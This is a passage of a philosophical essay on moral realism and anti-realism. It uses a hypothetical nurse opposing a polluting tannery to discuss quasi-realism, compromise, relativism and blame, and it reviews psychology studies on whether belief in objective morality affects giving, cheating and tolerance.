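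Simon Blackburn can agree with everything that Enoch wants to say here. On his view, quasi-realism, people who express attitudes are entitled to talk as realists do. When the nurse says, "The tannery would be wrong even if I approved of it", she is making another moral judgement. She imagines a version of herself who doesn't mind sick children and condemns that person by the values she has now. For Blackburn, cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims. Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, quotes his remark that we *say* cruelty is wrong because of our responses, "but it is not because of them that it is so".

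This also explains the spinach joke. The child dislikes a taste, so if he came to like it, he would have nothing left to object to. But the nurse objects to an illness, which the children would still have if she stopped minding.

Enoch grants that his tests show only what people take themselves to be doing when they make moral claims. Religious believers may pass the same tests when they talk about their doctrines, but that doesn't make the doctrines true. Other habits suggest people are less sure that morality is objective. People seem unwilling to defer to experts on moral questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, though they do defer to chemists about what is in the river.

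Quasi-realism therefore lets the nurse say that the council is mistaken and mean it. The council can say the same about her, and Blackburn, like Scott Alexander's outside observer, has no neutral way to decide between them. A realist believes that one side is right, but each side can claim to be that side, and realists disagree about how anyone could know. Street asks why evolution should have given us accurate beliefs about values that don't depend on us. Parfit answered by relying on some of those same beliefs, such as the belief that pain is bad. Street calls this unacceptable, while Richard Chappell, in his essay for the collection, thinks realists may appeal to any of their beliefs. If Chappell is right, the nurse may rely on her conviction that the marsh people count, but a realist in the town may equally rely on his conviction that they don't.

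Agreeing on what is true might not settle what to do. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane discusses a case of Street's in which different communities use different evaluative terms, and allows that each may be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Suppose the town uses "right" for acts that add most to the welfare of townspeople, and the nurse uses it for acts that add most to everyone's welfare. Then "keeping the tannery open is right" is true in the town's language and false in hers. Both can accept this and still disagree about whether to close the tannery. Clarke-Doane thinks the underlying problem is about action rather than truth.

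### A moral argument against both sides

Erdur, in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, thinks realists and anti-realists both give a bad answer to the moral question of why wrong acts are ultimately wrong. The anti-realists she has in mind say such acts are wrong because of people's judgements. Their critics ask whether genocide would then be permissible if most people approved of it. Realists say such acts are wrong because an independent reality makes them wrong. So Erdur asks whether genocide would be permissible if it involved the same suffering but no independent reality made it wrong. She says it would surely still be wrong because of the pain, suffering and loss.

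A realist may object that moral truths are necessary, so it makes no sense to imagine them being different. Erdur answers that a necessary truth can still be irrelevant. Two and two necessarily make four, but saying that slavery was wrong for that reason would be an absurd moral claim.

This is a good argument against anyone who cites moral reality as what is wrong with the tannery. But most realists would cite the sick children, and then say it is an objective fact that the children's sickness makes the tannery wrong. If a doctor says that smoking caused a patient's cancer, and adds that this is an objective fact, she hasn't named a second cause. Erdur admits that she hasn't ruled out that realism can be morally neutral in this way. Blackburn can defend himself similarly, since he uses attitudes to explain what people are doing when they call something wrong, not to explain why it is wrong.

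Her argument is still useful to the nurse. If the councillor asks why he should care, the nurse should talk about the children, as a realist would. She shouldn't reply "because I do" or "because my country does", since neither is her reason.

### Should the nurse be willing to compromise?

Enoch also argues from how people should behave when they disagree. Suppose we are spending the afternoon together, and I want to see a film while you want to play tennis. We should toss a coin or take turns, and it would be wrong for me to insist on the film. But suppose we find a stray dog (the example is from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Taking Morality Seriously*). I want to look after it until we find the owner, and you want to torture it. I shouldn't toss a coin, but Enoch argues that I would have to if moral disputes were only conflicts between preferences. In that case, the nurse on the island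 would have to accept a compromise such as dumping the waste on alternate days, and the marsh people would be ill half as often.

In *Shameless Realism Goes Robust*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Enoch notes that some people who reject his realism say they can explain the difference. Manne and Sobel doubt that preferences in general call for compromise. If you own two watches and I have none and want both, you don't owe me one. If you want to eat sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you needn't mix them. The case of the film and the tennis is special because both people want above all to spend the afternoon together.

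They suggest that people may stand their ground when it is important that they get their way, whatever kind of disagreement it is. To test this, they change one thing at a time:

| | Trivial | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | One friend wants a film and the other wants tennis | One wants to torture a dog and the other wants tennis |
| Moral view | One thinks it is slightly better to volunteer for a film society, and the other for a tennis charity | One thinks it is fine to hurt dogs and the other thinks it is wrong |

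Most people would compromise in both trivial cases and refuse to in both important ones. Similarly, a wife may keep shrimp out of the meals she shares with her husband whether she finds it disgusting or thinks eating it is wrong. This answers Enoch convincingly because it explains his examples without treating moral disputes as special.

Sinclair gives a related answer for non-cognitivists. People endorse some of their concerns on reflection, resist losing them, think them very important and hope others will come to share them, as an environmentalist might with the wish to protect wilderness. He thinks people needn't give up such a concern on the toss of a coin just because somebody disagrees. The nurse's concern for the marsh people is clearly of this kind.

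Unfortunately, so might the town's pride in its tannery. Sinclair accepts this. In one of his examples, two nations claim the same small island in a river, each needs it for its national story, and both may stand their ground. So his argument permits the nurse to hold out but doesn't require the council to give way. Manne and Sobel could say that children's health is more important than pride, and not only to the nurse. They leave open whether every anti-realist is entitled to say that something is important, and not just important to someone. Blackburn would treat the claim that health is more important as another moral judgement, and the nurse can make it with some confidence.

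It is also a mistake to treat the nurse and the council as the only parties. If preferences call for impartiality, those of the 100 marsh people should count too, weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose. On that basis, closing the tannery wins by 5,000 to 1,800. Enoch's principle of impartiality therefore favours the nurse more than he suggests, although the council may not accept the principle.

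### Blame and force

The nurse may still be unsure whether she can blame the councillor. Stephen Darwall, another contributor to Singer's collection, ties moral obligation to blame. According to Sepielli, Darwall thinks people are blameworthy only if they can hold themselves to account, which they can do only if they can be motivated to do the act. On this view, if nothing could move the councillor to help the marsh, he isn't blameworthy. Sepielli suggests that a realist could say the councillor has a reason to help but also an excuse. Even then, the realist would have no more right to blame him than the nurse has.

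Few people are that unreachable. Williams later pointed out that most people want the respect of people they respect, so blame can help to create a reason that wasn't there before. The councillor may not care about the river, but he may hate to hear his old schoolteacher say she is ashamed of him, though the same words from a foreign nurse would probably affect him less.

Using force is a separate matter, and being right about morality isn't enough to justify it. I may know that my neighbour shouldn't lie to his wife and still have no right to lock him in his house. People also restrain a violent, delirious man without assuming he has any reason to cooperate. In both cases, it matters what the person is doing to others and how much harm using force would do.

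A utilitarian can make that judgement without believing in moral truth. Suppose the nurse could block the waste pipe one night. The marsh people would gain 5,000 units and the town would lose 1,800, so she should block it if there were no other effects. But if the town responded with riots that cost another 4,000 units, the overall result would be a loss of 800 units, and she should leave the pipe alone. The councillor may call her a despot, Bentham's word for people who imposed their own feelings on everybody. She can answer that the town already imposes its choices on the people who have to drink its waste. This may not persuade him, but claiming to have an objective moral truth on her side would be no more persuasive.

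### When the standard belongs to a culture

So far the nurse has relied on her own values. A relativist might say instead that utilitarianism is true for her culture and false for the town's. Gilbert Harman defended a view of this kind in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He thought that when we say someone morally ought to do something, we assume he shares an implicit agreement with us that gives him a motive to do it. One of his examples is a contented employee of a murder gang who grew up respecting only its members. Harman thought we could call this man an enemy and try to stop him, but that it would be odd to say he *ought* not to kill his next victim. On this view, the nurse could say that the tannery is a terrible thing, but not that the councillor ought to close it, unless he has some motive to.

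She therefore has to give up one form of words, though Foot would let her keep it. Harman's account of the agreement is more worrying for the marsh people. He used it to explain why most people think the duty not to harm others is much stronger than the duty to help them. Rich and poor both gain from a ban on harm, but the poor gain much more than the rich from a duty to help, so a bargain between them will produce a strong ban and a weak duty. If the townspeople have nothing to fear from the marsh people, they may see no need to agree even to a ban on harming them. The marsh people would then be in the same position as the sick neighbour whom Gauthier's bargain left out.

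David Wong argued in *Moral Relativity* (1984) and *Natural Moralities* (2006) that more than one morality is true, but that not every morality is adequate. An adequate one has to help people cooperate, and its justification can't depend on falsehoods. Many societies have defended the low status of some group by saying that its members are stupid or feel less pain. If the town says this about the marsh people, its morality fails Wong's test, and the teacher can say so without appealing to foreign values. The test is less useful if the town admits that the marsh people suffer as much as anyone but says it doesn't care. The teacher would then have to argue that a morality that permits poisoning a tenth of the island doesn't help the islanders cooperate.

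Some people conclude from relativism that outsiders shouldn't interfere. Williams thought this was plainly confused, because "nobody should interfere with another society" is itself a rule for all societies. Wong gave a better argument for restraint. Many of us already believe that we shouldn't interfere with other people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. If there is no single true morality, we will be able to justify interference less often. But the same principle counts against the tannery, which interferes with the marsh people in a way that nobody could justify to them.

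A utilitarianism that rests on a culture's values need not weaken its own demand to count outsiders equally. Suppose that most people in the nurse's country care about everyone's welfare, including that of foreigners. Their standard comes from their own culture, but it covers the welfare of people everywhere. When they apply it to the island, they count the marsh people in full and get the same loss of 3,200 units as any other utilitarian. The standard's authority is limited, because they can't claim that the council has a reason to accept it, but this doesn't limit whose welfare it counts.

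But it is risky to make the culture the reason for counting outsiders. Suppose that after a bad recession 60 per cent of the nurse's compatriots decide that foreigners don't matter. If foreigners counted only because her culture accepted that they did, they no longer count, whereas if the nurse counts them because she cares about them, she still has her reason. So in this case utilitarianism protects outsiders better as a personal goal than as a cultural standard, even though fewer people hold it as a personal goal.

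The teacher has a worse problem under the crudest form of relativism, on which an act is right if the majority in a society approves of it. Her claim that the tannery is wrong is false until she persuades the majority, and then it becomes true. Few reformers have thought of themselves this way. Harman and Wong avoid this result because they let her appeal to principles that her neighbours already accept but haven't applied consistently.

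The crude view also doesn't settle when she has won. Suppose she persuades 420 of the 900 townspeople to oppose the tannery. They are a minority in the town, so by the town's standards the tannery is still right. If the 100 marsh people count too, 520 of the island's 1,000 people oppose it, and it is wrong. The islanders would have to agree on whether the marsh people belong to their society before they could find out what its standards are.

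## Do people behave differently when they think morality is not objective?

Mill claimed that believing duty is objective doesn't make people obey it more reliably, and Greene claimed that this belief makes their conflicts worse. Psychologists have since run experiments relevant to both claims. Asking people to think of morality as objective may make them more generous for a few minutes, but there is little evidence that people who reject objective morality behave worse. People who accept it do tend to be less tolerant of those who disagree with them, though the intolerance may come before the belief.

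### What do people think before anyone prompts them?

Goodwin and Darley (2008) began *The psychology of meta-ethics* by asking 50 Princeton undergraduates to rate 26 statements about ethics, science, social convention and taste, and to say whether each was true, false or an opinion. The researchers then told the students that someone else had disagreed with some of their answers. Replying that the other person was surely mistaken counted towards a belief in objective truth, while replying that perhaps neither of them was mistaken counted against it.

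On this measure, the students treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific facts and clearly more objective than conventions or tastes. But their answers depended heavily on the issue. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reports that 83 per cent of people in Goodwin and Darley's research gave an objectivist answer about robbery, and only 17 per cent did about euthanasia.

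Critics doubt that these questions measure belief in objective truth. Suppose two Bostonians disagree about whether it is wrong to rob a bank. A cultural relativist can say that one of them is mistaken, because their shared culture has only one dominant view of bank robbery. Based on that answer, Goodwin and Darley would count the relativist as believing in objective truth. The choice between "true", "false" and "opinion" has a similar fault, since a subjectivist also thinks that moral statements can be true. Some people may also circle "true" because they think robbery is wrong. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, set out these doubts and add that many people may have no view on whether morality is objective and pick whichever answer seems most reasonable.

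The survey in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019) was meant to improve on earlier work. Participants first learned the difference between a moral claim, such as "Eating meat is wrong", and a claim about the nature of morality, and had to pass two tests on it or read the explanation again. They then chose between theories, metaphors and comparisons, such as whether moral facts are more like discoveries, cultural inventions or illusions. They gave anti-realist answers to 87 per cent of the questions about morality in general and 92 per cent of those about particular issues. Many seemed to think that moral truth depends on both their own beliefs and their culture's.

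These percentages are probably too high. When participants chose between theories, four of the six options were anti-realist, so someone who answered at random would have looked like an anti-realist two times out of three. In their review, Pölzler and Wright list the view that morality depends on God's commands as a form of non-objectivism, though the survey labels it a kind of realism. Some of the 87 per cent may therefore be religious answers. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that ordinary people are firm moral realists, and earlier studies found that most people treat some moral issues as objective and others as not objective.

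People also misread even simple statements about the subject. In one experiment by Moss and colleagues, participants read the views of two people who each said explicitly that their view applied to all moral issues. Yet 42 per cent of participants thought at least one of the two meant only some issues.

### Do people give more when they think of objective morality?

Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested this with real donations. Durwin raised money on the street near subway stations in Boston for a charity that helps poor children around the world. He spoke to 138 people. Before describing the charity, he asked some of them whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong, wherever in the world you come from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our morals, so that there are no absolute right answers. The rest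 heard neither question.

In the second experiment, which was online, the researchers asked people how much of a hypothetical $20 they would give to a charity of their choice, and analysed 191 answers. This time the anti-realist question included the claim that it is up to each person to discover their own moral truths, and the control group answered a question about online research.

| Question beforehand | Street: people who donated | Online: average gift | Online: people who would give something |
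|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 23 of 46 (50%) | $9.86 | 59 of 74 (80%) |
| Anti-realist | 11 of 45 (24%) | $7.32 | 52 of 58 (90%) |
| Control | 11 of 47 (23%) | $6.17 | 53 of 59 (90%) |

Young and Durwin report that the donation rate doubled in the street study, and the donor counts in the table follow from their test statistics. Online, the average gift was about a third of a standard deviation higher after the realist question than after the anti-realist one, a fairly small effect.

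For a utilitarian who doesn't believe in moral truth, the most important comparison is between the last two rows. People who had just agreed that there are no absolute right answers gave about as often as people who had heard no question. The gap between the realist and anti-realist groups therefore seems to come from the realist question raising donations.

Even the rise in giving is uncertain. The street result would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance if four of the 23 donors in the realist group had said no. Durwin knew the hypothesis and had to try to persuade people who first refused, so he may have tried harder with some than with others. Young and Durwin say that canvassers who didn't know the hypothesis got the same basic pattern, which partly answers this worry. The two experiments also differed in how giving rose. On the street, more people gave after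 the realist question. Online, the share who would give something was no higher, but the average rose because more people offered the full $20.

The question also may not have made people think of morality as objective. It was about whether some things are right or wrong wherever you are from, which is a claim about universality. The nurse could say yes because she condemns cruelty everywhere. The words "wherever you happen to be from" may also have reminded people that children abroad matter as much as children in Boston, just before someone asked them to help children abroad. All but one of the people on the street said yes to whichever question they heard, so the experiment did not compare people who believe in moral truth with people who don't.

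### Do people cheat more after reading about relativism?

Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported in 2013 that people do behave differently. Participants who read a relativist argument in favour of a controversial cultural practice cheated more in a dice game than those who read an absolutist argument. In another test, participants imagined that a shop had marked a $4 item at 4 cents by mistake. Those who had read about relativism said they were more likely to pay the lower price.

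This may be less of a problem than it seems for anyone who recommends giving up moral truth. Somebody who has just read a defence of a practice that most people around them condemn may feel that rules in general are looser than they thought, without concluding that no moral claim is true independently of what people care about. A utilitarian who does accept that conclusion still has her reason not to cheat if cheating leaves other people worse off.

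In the undergraduate thesis *Moral Relativism, Religion, Darwinism, and Unethical Behavior*, O'Boyle (2018) had 250 people online read a short passage about God, evolution or planets, then asked them the same question about the mispriced item. The passages made no significant difference to how relativist people were or to which price they would pay. Because the passages didn't significantly change people's relativism, the results don't contradict Rai and Holyoak, but they suggest that reading a short passage doesn't easily shift such views.

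Similar experiments have replicated poorly. Young and Durwin cite a 2008 study in which people cheated less after listing the Ten Commandments, and suggest that religious and moral reminders may work by making people think of morality as objective. The original effect was moderate, at 0.48 standard deviations. Verschuere led an attempt to repeat the study (*Do Moral Reminders Reduce Cheating?*, 2018). The Association for Psychological Science reports that the effect did not reappear in the main analysis, which covered 4,674 participants in 19 laboratories.

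Another well-known study found that people cheat more after reading that free will is an illusion. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues tried to reproduce this result in five studies of 162 to 982 participants each (*Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*). They largely failed, and concluded that beliefs about free will are harder to change than earlier researchers had assumed.

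Neither failure is direct evidence about moral realism. But the experiments on donations and on relativism used the same kind of method, with samples no larger than those in the earlier, misleading studies, and independent teams don't seem to have repeated them. So it would be unwise to tell the nurse that her opinions about metaethics make her more likely to cheat.

### Does belief in moral truth make people less tolerant?

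Goodwin and Darley found in 2012 that people who treat a moral issue as objective feel less comfortable with someone who disagrees with them about it, even after allowing for how strongly they hold their own opinion. Pölzler and Wright say that researchers have replicated the link between objectivism and intolerance several times, but it is less clear whether the experiments that try to change people's views about objectivity would replicate.

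Greene wants people to give up belief in moral truth in order to calm their disputes, which would work only if the belief helps cause the disputes. Several studies suggest that the cause can also run the other way. People gave more objectivist answers after arguing to win than after arguing to learn, and when they had a stronger wish to punish the offender. When researchers made people more tolerant of other groups, those people became less inclined to see morality as objective. A town already fighting about its swimming pool may come to believe in moral truth partly because of the fight, in which case talking the residents out of the belief might do little to end the fight.

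Moss and colleagues propose that people use such statements to signal whether they will tolerate disagreement. In their first study, 210 Americans read about a man called John. Half read that he thought only one answer could be correct when people disagree about morality, and half that he thought each side could be correct by its own standards. Participants rated the relativist John as more tolerant, more empathic and of better character, and said they would rather have him as a neighbour or friend. In a second study, 200 people rated both kinds of person side by side. They again preferred the relativist, but thought the objectivist took morality more seriously. They also thought the objectivist was more likely to consider them bad people if they disagreed with him.

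This gives some support to Greene's advice about how to talk. A negotiator who claims that her side has the moral truth will probably seem unwilling to listen to the other side. However, the ratings changed when participants knew whether the person agreed with them about a particular issue, and people can welcome an objectivist who takes their side. The experiments also measured first impressions of strangers, not whether two groups could reach a deal. People who dislike a neighbour's opinions about Sundays may still agree with him on a pool's opening hours.

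Belief in moral truth could make people both more generous and more hostile. Young and Durwin consider this possibility because other researchers have linked moral conviction to suicide bombing and war. They point out that the people who commit such violence may regard it as a duty. On that view, belief in objective morality makes people do more of whatever they already think is right, so its effect is good only if their moral views are correct. An unpublished pilot study by Young, Durwin and a colleague did not find that moral realists were more supportive of punishment.

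### How many utilitarians reject moral truth?

Hare and Smart show that a person can combine utilitarianism with anti-realism, but not how often people do. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. About 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, the broader view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. If anti-realists were as likely as anyone else to be consequentialists, about 8 per cent would hold both views. From these totals alone, the actual share could be anywhere from zero to 26 per cent.

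Effective altruists are a more practical group to ask because many of them give away a lot of money. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent saw effective altruism as a project that makes no claims about what people ought to do, and 12.5 per cent took the opposite view. But in a 2017 survey of members, 56.5 per cent called it a duty or obligation, and 37.7 per cent an opportunity.

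So a large minority of members give, or at least belong to a movement devoted to giving, without describing it as a duty. This doesn't show what they think about moral truth. Someone who calls giving a duty may be a non-cognitivist like Hare, and a realist may think that giving a tenth of your income is admirable but optional. The surveys also don't compare how much the two groups give, as a test of Mill's claim would require.

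### What can a brief prompt show about a lifelong view?

An experiment that asked people a question outside a subway station tells us little about the nurse, who has thought for years that there are no moral facts. If the question has an effect, it works by making one idea prominent for a few minutes. Young and Durwin say the effect would probably disappear if people heard both views together, and anyone who has thought about metaethics for long already has both in mind.

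The experiments also end too soon to answer Mill's question, which was whether people silence their consciences when duty becomes inconvenient. Some of the donors in Boston pledged to give every month, but they could cancel with a phone call, and the researchers could not find out whether they kept paying. A donor may not find her pledge inconvenient until three years later, when she wants a new kitchen.

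A person who hears for the first time that morality has no right answers may treat this as an excuse, and Young and Durwin admit that their first anti-realist question may have given participants one. Someone who has believed it for ten years may have found other reasons to keep her promises or may have stopped keeping them, and we can't learn from a brief prompt which is more common.

Researchers could instead compare people who already hold the two views. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust studied ethics professors, many of whom have thought about the question for decades. Their observations suggested that metaethical views may make no difference to behaviour, but they relied on what the professors said about themselves. Such comparisons also can't separate the effect of metaethics from the effects of other differences between the groups. In O'Boyle's sample, for example, older people were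 less relativist and less willing to pay the mistaken price, so comparing relativists with everyone else would partly be comparing the young with the old.

A better study would follow people for years and record how much they gave before and after they changed their minds about moral truth. It would still have to account for religion, because many people who stop believing in moral truth stop believing in God around the same time. If they then gave less, it might be because they no longer went to a church that collected donations.
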